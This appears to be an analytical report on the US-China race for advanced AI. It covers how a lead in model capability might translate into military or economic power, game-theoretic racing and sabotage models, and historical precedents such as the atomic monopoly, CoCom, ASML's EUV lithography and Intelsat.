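METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Recent estimates put the doubling time of this length at about 4 months, compared with about 196 days in METR's longer record since 2019. If the doubling time is d, a leader that is ahead by time L has models that can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as its rival's can.

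| Lead time | Factor, doubling every 4 months | Factor, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 64 | 13 |

Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months could therefore mean anything from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 64.

The scale measures the length of task a model can finish, mostly in software, and not the value of the result, so even a factor of 64 doesn't mean 64 times as much power. An AI that can complete a month-long project might be decisive if the rival's AI can't, but it might give little advantage if the rival's engineers can split the project into short tasks for their own AI and check each one. Power also depends on compute and factories, which the ratio doesn't include.

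The table also shows that a lead need not widen. If both countries improve at the same rate, a 12-month lead stays at 12 months and a factor of 8 stays at 8. The gap grows only if the leader improves faster. Suppose AI research tools cut the leader's doubling time from four months to two, while the rival's stays at four. After a year the factor has grown from 8 to 64, and the rival would need 24 months to reach the level the leader has by then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a decisive advantage would need a gap of that kind. An AI one generation ahead might achieve little, even if one fifteen generations ahead could dominate.

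A rival can also shorten the lead by stealing the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a powerful state's best efforts. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that theft would become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. That would protect a leader that had already automated its research. But a rival that stole the weights shortly before then could start automating from almost the same point, if it had enough chips to use them.

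### Turning capability into power

Building new weapons and training people to use them takes time, and politics can add to the delay. The political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that the people carrying out even a brilliant AI plan would have conflicting interests. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing this probably depends more on government and society than on AI.

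Armies also take time to adopt software. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says the US military can need over 12 months to approve a model for national security work. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for recent operations in Iran. What matters in a war is the lead in systems that armies actually use:

lead in the field = lead in models + China's delay − America's delay

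If American models were three months ahead, but the US took 12 months to field a new capability and China took six, China would have it in the field three months earlier. The six-month figure is invented, but Graylin thinks Chinese agencies get through testing faster.

Cyberattacks are the best candidate for turning a lead in AI into power quickly, but victims can also quickly repair or disconnect their systems. Fearon concedes that an AI that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems would greatly help conventional forces, at least for a short time. He doesn't know whether such an AI is realistic.

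### Nuclear weapons as a countermeasure

China's nuclear weapons already give it a countermeasure to American dominance that doesn't depend on AI. Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, yet its bombs make it quite safe from invasion. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country with worse weapons can therefore prevail if it cares more about the outcome and accepts more risk.

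To escape nuclear deterrence, a country would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them in flight. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and thousands of steps would have to work without a full rehearsal. Fearon thinks even a superintelligent AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because no data exist to test the estimate. The defender also has many cheap countermeasures, such as adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or smuggling small bombs into enemy cities. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

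Fearon's argument weakens both the case for seeking a monopoly and the fear of losing one. If it is right, a Chinese lead would not let China conquer the United States either. The argument still allows for smaller gains, such as taking territory that a nuclear power considers marginal. It also doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons of their own, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so an American monopoly on frontier AI might give Washington more power over its allies than over China.

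Rendall and colleagues reply that people who speculate about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect the leading country's AI to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Fearon responds to such scenarios by arguing that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would create far bigger problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

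### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which calls its own conclusions tentative, asks whether the leader in AI could simply grow until other economies hardly mattered. At present, countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. AGI might change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers. Forethought models this with the formula

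Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed. In this formula the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose country A starts with an output of 30 and country B with 20, and k is such that A first grows at 3.3% a year. A is 1.5 times B's size at the start, twice its size after 15 years, 6 times after 27 years and 16 times after 29. In year 30 the formula gives A infinite output, so something physical must slow growth before then.

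Trade changes the result, because the United States has only about a quarter of world output and the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing everyone else, a country or a group that trades together needs more than half of world output. America and its allies together already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States could get there on its own, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70%. This presumably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from one-third to eight-thirds, since a 25% share can't rise eightfold.

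The strongest objection is that other countries would copy the new technologies. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are abroad. Forethought imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. If several American companies competed to sell the advice, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and their customers might turn to China.

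Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try this, as a group that keeps AI from authoritarian countries. Most economists, however, don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. And if Fearon is right, even a country with an economy many times larger than China's could not safely invade China, though it might buy influence almost everywhere else.

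### Racing teams and safety

Developers have more reason to cut corners when being first is more valuable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

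If the n teams know nobody's skill, including their own, each chooses

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

If they all know each other's skill, the best team chooses

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in skill over the second-best team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking.

When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill have a 50% chance of disaster, and five have an 80% chance. If the teams know each other's skill, the chances are 67% and 83% on average. If the enmity is halved, two uninformed teams take every precaution, but two informed teams still have a 42% chance of disaster.

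*Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information about rivals' capabilities increases the danger. In its model, a team that knows it is just behind has a reason to take risks, and the leader must then take risks to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race could be more stable. But Kreps is worried about war by miscalculation, while the model deals with accidents, so openness about capabilities might make war less likely and accidents more likely.

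Each team in the model is a developer rather than a country, so an American monopoly with four competing laboratories would still have four teams. It might not be much safer than an international race unless the companies minded losing to each other less than losing to China. The model also assumes that caution slows a developer down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect American speed so little that it is unclear whether they would slow the country down at all. If that is right, a laboratory has little to gain by cutting corners, though it might still do so if it believed that caution would slow it down.

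### Sabotage before a monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that a bid for an AI monopoly would provoke sabotage. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it is already the default and that governments should make it more stable.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a rough probability for each. China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70%). If so, China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney notes that the claims affect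 each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to escalate.

China would probably begin by launching cyberattacks on data centres or paying criminals to cut cables and damage power connections. More extreme and less likely options include killing researchers, firing missiles at data centres and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics.

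One objection is that AI has no clear red line. The United States could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be without the threat. China might also see no need to attack if it thinks it can copy American advances quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotaging data centres would not stop chips and algorithms from improving, so the standoff would probably only buy time. If data centres became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left.

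Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war over a technology that many of them still regard as science fiction, especially against a nuclear power. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think the danger would be greatest if one side could see the other's AI improving explosively, or if a crisis over Taiwan had already begun. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. So China might attack to prevent American dominance even if Fearon is right that such dominance is impossible.

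The theory also has conflicting implications for security. Delaney points out that people who want a MAIM standoff should oppose the strongest cybersecurity, since each side must be able to see and disrupt the other's work. People who want the United States to race should want hardened data centres and credible threats of retaliation, but those defences might persuade China to strike before they were in place.

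### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: that the United States loses, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of the AI. Losing control would also defeat the purpose of racing, because a country gains nothing from a system it does not control. Racing makes loss of control more likely by leaving less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

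Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the choice in the payoff table below, which shows what one country receives. Arrows show how they revise the numbers to account for the risks of a shared race and the doubts about decisive advantage.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

With the original numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the new ones, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint can last. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The table therefore supports restraint only if a country can trust its rival or influence its choice. The paper takes no position on what to do about a rival certain to race. It describes that case as unrealistic, because China does not seem to be racing to AGI now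 and an American sprint might make it start. Brundage and Werner warn that if China's leaders thought American AI threatened their rule, they could push to build a 5-to-10-gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could.

Graylin prefers to compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, superintelligence is the stag, and the United States is hunting it alone while China catches hares by putting ordinary AI to use. The comparison assumes that superintelligence is worth having only if both countries pursue it together. People who expect it to bring a decisive advantage think one country could build it alone and keep it for itself.

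The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that a Chinese system close to the American one might even make the world safer, noting that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly. But some Chinese gains could be destabilising, since a rival that is catching up may frighten the leader into acting early.

### What allies would change

Sharing with allies affects every part of the timing condition. Allied chips, electricity, researchers and customers could increase the lead, and allied factories could shorten the time needed to turn better AI into power. China would need longer to catch up if allies withheld machines and chips from it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging allied projects would also reduce the number of teams, and promising a share of the winnings would reduce the enmity between the remaining teams.

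Partners also slow decisions down. If joint development added six months to the lead but the governments needed eight more months to agree on how to use each system, the United States would have been better placed alone. Sharing the weights also creates more places from which they can be stolen. If each site holding them had a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 19% with four sites and 64% with twenty. This risk is mainly a reason not to give allies the weights. Allies who use the model through American servers add customers and revenue without creating another copy of the weights, though their access gives outsiders another way to distil the model.

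More sites would also make sabotage harder, since China could not stop the work by disabling a few American data centres. But a data centre in Japan or Norway would make that country a target. Allies would want a say in decisions that might bring an attack on their territory, and consulting them would again slow those decisions.

Forethought raises a further problem for any group that tries to outgrow everyone else: the group could itself split. If 100 people have equal shares of the world economy, and 51 of them trade only with each other to leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. The United States would be the obvious leader of the second split, because its companies would have the models. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the group together. Selling allies a subscription to American AI is a weak commitment,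 because Washington can cancel it. Allies would be much harder to leave behind if they had rights in the system and working copies of it on their own soil.

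## History: earlier technology monopolies and shared technologies

The United States has tried both keeping powerful technologies to itself and sharing them. It had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies used a committee, CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods out of communist countries. In 1964 it founded Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which other countries held shares and votes, and in the 1990s it let the Dutch company ASML into its research on EUV lithography. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they include an ally that Washington shut out, allies it pressed into helping, and allies it made partners, and enough time has passed to see how each arrangement worked.

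### The atomic monopoly

Americans built the first atomic bomb, but physicists in several countries were working on nuclear fission by 1939, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In July 1941 a British committee known as MAUD reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Britain shared the report with American scientists that summer, and a Soviet agent in London got it to Moscow by October. Soviet leaders did nothing with it at first, because German troops were advancing on the capital and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project a year later.

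Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made building an atomic bomb his country's highest priority. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country, yet by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. About half of them were mining or looking for uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Spies sped up the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, reported in September 1945 on how much uranium-235 and plutonium the Americans were making. Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb the next month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Soviet designers copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly. They also learned from the intelligence that plutonium atoms sometimes split on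 their own, which affects how a bomb must work. They could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. They still had to make their own bomb material. Technical problems closed their first production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, only more slowly.

The United States also tried to control the supply of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, believed uranium was scarce, and he claimed in December 1945 that his country controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet territory. This worked for a while. A Soviet team that went to Germany in May 1945 found 100 tons hidden in a town there, which saved about a year on the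 first experimental reactor, but in August Soviet leaders still did not know where they would get uranium for the full project. In 1946 the Soviets discovered very large deposits in their zone of Germany, and uranium turned out to be fairly common. China can't mine EUV machines the way the Soviets mined uranium, so that chokepoint is probably harder to get around.

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in half the time American intelligence had predicted, according to Houghton's dissertation on the subject. The Soviet bomb was still late by the project's own schedule, because Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had first promised it for 1947. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that American decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on such forecasts. The American forecasters had an easier task than anyone estimating Chinese progress towards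 AGI, because they had one rival to watch and one well-defined event to predict.

The United States got surprisingly little from the Soviet Union while it had a monopoly on the bomb. It had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book. These were far too few to seriously threaten so large a country, and Moscow knew the numbers from Fuchs. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would put pressure on the Soviets, but the Americans had no clear strategy for turning it into concessions, or what Lohn calls a theory of victory. Stalin told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. He expected pressure and prepared for it by taking a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe.

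The bomb helped end the war with Japan, and it let the United States send most of its soldiers home while still offering Western Europe some protection. But a rival that expects to have the same weapon in a few years has good reason to refuse concessions until then.

### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain had given the Americans the MAUD report and sent scientists to Los Alamos. Roosevelt had promised Churchill in wartime agreements that the two countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended most of this cooperation. It put nuclear weapons and materials under a government commission and barred Americans from giving weapons information to any foreign country, including allies. Most members of Congress did not know about Roosevelt's promises when they voted.

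Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, wanted Britain to have its own atomic bomb, partly because he resented how James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, had talked to him. The British government decided to build one in January 1947, although the country was close to bankruptcy. Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

Meanwhile, the United States needed Britain's cooperation over uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the two countries had been dividing. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have most of the ore and gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of technical information.

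Full cooperation did not resume until 1958, after the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons on their own. Britain qualified, and its weapons scientists have worked closely with American ones ever since. France did not qualify, and tested its own bomb in 1960.

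Cutting Britain off could not protect the most important secrets, because Fuchs had already given them to Moscow by the time Congress passed the act. Supporters of exclusion had a case, since Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British, and his arrest in 1950 also damaged talks about restoring cooperation. The main effect of exclusion was that a close ally spent scarce money repeating work its own scientists had helped to do the first time.

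### CoCom and the limits of allied controls

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in January 1950 with seven members and later added Japan and most of NATO. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Its members met in Paris, agreed unanimously on lists of controlled goods and applied them through their own export rules. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the committee in detail.

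There were separate lists for munitions and atomic energy, and members rarely argued about either. They argued about the industrial list, which covered civilian goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. It had three grades:

- goods that members could not sell to communist countries without CoCom's permission
- goods that they could sell in limited quantities
- goods that they could sell freely if they monitored the use and reported the sale.

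At first, American aid held the committee together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the aid had fallen to about $2 billion, while the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. With more trade and less aid at stake, the allies had less reason to accept the controls Washington wanted. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and then fell to 118 by mid-1958. CIA analysts later wrote that controls continued to loosen through 1979 because the Soviet Union was learning to make the goods itself, countries outside CoCom were selling them, and many members wanted the trade.

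A firm that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to seek an exception, and CoCom usually agreed. In 1977 it considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those, yet American exporters had made about two-fifths of all the requests. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests they made so many because American firms led in computers, which were among the most common items on the embargo list. Europeans saw hypocrisy, and some suspected Washington of delaying its allies' sales so that American firms could sell first. A later panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, looked for evidence of this on visits to Europe and Asia and found none, according to its report, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

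The suspicion grew out of earlier disputes. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain refused. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry. Twenty years later the Reagan administration tried to block European equipment that relied on American technology from being used in a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to deliver it anyway, and Reagan backed down within months. The National Academies panel found that foreign officials and businesspeople resented American claims to control re-exports far out of proportion to the rules' actual effect on them. They took the rules as a sign that the United States did not trust them.

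Some controlled goods still reached the Soviet bloc. French semiconductor technology went to Poland and probably helped Soviet chip makers. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment in the early 1980s that could make quieter submarine propellers. The panel thought the biggest weakness was exports to third countries, because few members checked what happened to goods after they reached a buyer in a neutral country. It also blamed the list's length. Removing an item took a unanimous vote, so one government could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and the others would then enforce it carelessly. In January 1988, the members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly and to shorten the list, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

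How much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union, whose planned economy was bad at using new technology anyway, is hard to judge. European and Japanese officials in the 1970s thought that it made some difference, but not much. The Soviet Union had little to sell in return for Western machines, so it could not have bought many. China can pay, and its trade with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands is far more valuable to them than Soviet trade was to CoCom's members. A modern CoCom would therefore have a larger effect and be harder to maintain.

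CoCom closed in 1994 because the Cold War was over. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, gives no member a veto over another's exports.

### How EUV lithography became Dutch

Researchers in Japan, the United States and Europe worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography long before anyone could sell a machine that used it. Bell Labs, IBM, the Pentagon's research agency and the national laboratories spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on it, according to the essay *How ASML Got EUV*. Much of the laboratories' early work came from the missile defence programme of the 1980s. Then the government cut funding, and American chip makers feared that the technology would be lost.

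Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to rescue research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In March 1997 they agreed to give three national laboratories $250 million over three years, covering the full cost of the work. Other American companies could join for at least $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008) records that the consortium later extended the programme to six years.

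The chip makers needed a toolmaker because they wanted better chips but did not plan to build lithography machines themselves. American toolmakers had less than 10% of the world market, while Japan's Nikon had about half. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, describe the dispute that followed. Critics said that Nikon would take publicly funded technology and put its American competitors out of business. The consortium's supporters answered that the chip makers were paying and had a right to the best supplier they could find.

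ASML got into EUV-LLC, but Nikon did not. Washington approved ASML's entry after the company promised to set up a factory and a research centre in the United States, and Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) announced its contract in June 1999. Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the main American lithography company, for $1.6 billion. The US government reviewed the sale on national security grounds and set conditions. EE Times, quoted in the forum thread *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*, reported that ASML had to make a good-faith effort to sell Tinsley, a subsidiary with valuable lens-polishing technology, within six months.

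ASML then took most of two decades to turn the research into a product. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of the company and contribute €1.38 billion to its research. The first commercial electronics made with EUV came out in 2019, according to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. By then Nikon and Canon had given up on EUV. The United States now depended on a Dutch company, which American officials had preferred to depending on a Japanese one.

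Not all the American chip makers benefited as they had hoped, either. Intel had led the consortium, but TSMC and Samsung put EUV into mass production years before Intel did.

The conditions from 1999 and 2001 covered factories, research and lenses, and gave the US government no authority over ASML's exports. When ASML wanted to ship an EUV machine to China in 2018, the Dutch government had to decide whether to allow it. American re-export rules covered foreign machines with more than 25% American content, and the EUV machine had less, according to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*. So American officials, up to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, lobbied the Dutch for months, and ASML never shipped the machine.

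Washington does have other means of influence. CSET's *Key Takeaways Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* notes that ASML reportedly makes only 15% of its EUV machine in-house. Some of its most important suppliers are American. But using ASML's dependence on them against the Dutch would also hurt TSMC, and through it Nvidia. The United States has strong leverage but still needs the Netherlands to agree.

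### Intelsat: a consortium with an American majority

In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a global network alone, or let the telephone company AT&T do so. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives two reasons why it chose to work with other countries instead. American officials wanted to impress developing countries, which AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. Other countries would also have to build ground stations or let someone else build them, so Washington could not impose a system without their cooperation.

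In 1962 Congress set up Comsat, a private communications satellite company. The president chose three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own the satellites, with Comsat as manager. The European governments had considered building a rival but lacked the technology.

Each member's share of the vote depended on its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60%. New members could reduce the American share, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share, which meant winning over some Europeans. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days on matters such as budgets and contracts, this requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada,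 Japan and Australia. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

Members put up capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to the inventions and technical data. To see who really earned money from this, let R be the total that users pay in a year and C the cost of running the system. A member with a share s of both the use and the investment pays sR and gets back s(R − C), so its net payment is

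sR − s(R − C) = sC

which is simply its share of the costs. Intelsat was thus closer to a club for sharing costs than to a source of profit for governments. National telephone companies earned money by reselling the connections, and manufacturers earned it by building satellites. Members were supposed to get contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies matched the best price and quality. That favoured the Americans, who had the most experience. Hughes Aircraft of California built the first Intelsat satellite, launched in 1965.

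Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The American position within it weakened sooner, as expected, since the founding agreement was interim. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and required Comsat to hand over management. Regional systems took some of Intelsat's business in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took more in the 1990s. Governments privatised it in 2001, after cheap competition and the end of the Cold War had removed most of their reasons for running it.

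The United States did not share everything. It was the only partner that could launch large satellites, and when France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. The Europeans had already begun work on their own rocket, Ariane, and the episode became a standard argument for it. Ariane first flew in 1979 and later took much of the commercial launch market. Britain had reacted similarly to the McMahon Act by building its own bomb, though it had been shut out completely, whereas the Europeans were shareholders in Intelsat.

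Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint AGI project because it gave the United States control and its allies a real say, and because its founders set it up in only two years. A later Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, builds on this model. Forethought doesn't claim that a joint project would be desirable. One reader of the forum copy of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thinks that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading beyond such a project, and that this could be reason enough to reject it. Intelsat does little to answer this objection, because it deliberately gave its members the technical information.

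### Duration, allies and money

| Case | How long the exclusive position lasted | Why it ended | Effect on allies | Who earned the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | A huge Soviet effort, helped by spies | Britain, shut out, built its own bomb | Almost nobody; governments paid |
| CoCom | 44 years of partial denial, never a monopoly | The Cold War ended | They helped, but resented American re-export rules | Firms in neutral countries and laxer members gained sales |
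| EUV lithography | Since 2019, in ASML's hands | It has not ended | One ally gained a monopoly and Japan's toolmakers lost out | ASML and its suppliers, then chip makers |
| Intelsat | Over a decade of near-monopoly | Regional satellites, then cables | They shared control but built their own rockets | Telephone companies and mainly American manufacturers |

The shared technologies stayed exclusive for longer than the bomb did, but sharing was probably not the main reason. Stalin would have wanted a bomb whether or not the Americans shared theirs with Britain. But the Soviet Union had little need for a global satellite network, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic, and it launched a small rival to Intelsat only in 1971. China's attitude to advanced AI chips looks much more like Stalin's attitude to the bomb, and an American offer to share with Japan or Britain would not change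 that.

Allies behaved differently when the United States shared its technology. When Washington would not share bombs and rockets, Britain and France built their own bombs and Europe built its own rocket. Washington shared satellite communications through Intelsat, and the allies did not build a serious rival until the 1980s, by which time they had gained the technical knowledge to do so. The American experience with ASML also fits this pattern, since the Dutch had no reason to develop an alternative to a technology they were already selling.

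The atomic bomb brought in no revenue, so the American lead in it depended on what Congress would pay. Customers paid for Intelsat's later satellites and ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and some of ASML's customers paid before the machines worked. AI companies also need customers to fund the next generation of their technology, so Intelsat and EUV are better guides than the bomb to the economics of AI, though they may be worse guides to the military rivalry.

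### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fuchs gave Moscow a design, but the Soviet Union still needed years and hundreds of thousands of workers to turn it into a bomb. A spy who stole the weights of a frontier model would have a finished product that runs on any large enough set of chips. Theft therefore matters more in AI, at least at first. But a stolen model would be well behind the frontier within a year or two, while the plutonium bomb was still a formidable weapon ten years later.

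CoCom's members could stop physical goods at a port, but they had much more trouble controlling knowledge. In the 1970s, some members told the Americans that they had no legal power to control it. Distillation and remote access don't require a physical shipment either.

The nuclear precedent fits chips better than it fits models. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses this comparison to argue that nuclear-style institutions could work for AI. Belfield acknowledges that the argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of advanced chips. The argument also concerns who can train a model, and the institutions would not help much once the weights had leaked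 to someone with enough chips to run them.

Ownership is also different. The American government owned the bomb and nearly all the material for making it, so Congress could cut off Britain with one law, the McMahon Act. Today's frontier models belong to private companies with foreign customers, foreign staff and shareholders who expect a return, and a similar law for AI would take away much of their market. Comsat is perhaps the nearest precedent, since it was a private company carrying out a national policy. But Congress created Comsat for that purpose before there was a satellite business, while OpenAI and Google would have to give up business they already have.

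The United States was also less dependent on its allies in the earlier cases. It needed Congolese uranium for the bomb and foreign ground stations for Intelsat, but it could make the satellites and rockets itself. It cannot make frontier AI chips in quantity without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Forethought thinks this dependence would give allies better terms in a joint AI project than the founders of Intelsat got, though it might also slow the negotiations.

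The end of the atomic monopoly was easy to date. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the test in September 1949. No comparable event would show that China had caught up in AI. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, shares Kahl's doubt that there is a finish line, and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence first. CoCom faced a milder version of this problem with computers, which improved so fast that its members argued for ten years over which ones to control. A law like the one of 1958, which rewarded allies for substantial progress, would be very hard to write for AI because officials would have to agree on what counts as progress and keep revising the definition.

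## Measurement: how large the American lead is and how it erodes

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones in 2026 range from about one month to eleven. Most of the spread comes from differences in what people measure and how they convert it into time. Some of the best-known figures aren't given in months. Stanford University's AI Index, for example, found a gap of only 2.7% between the scores of the top American and Chinese models in March (Caixin Global, 2026).

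### Turning an index into months

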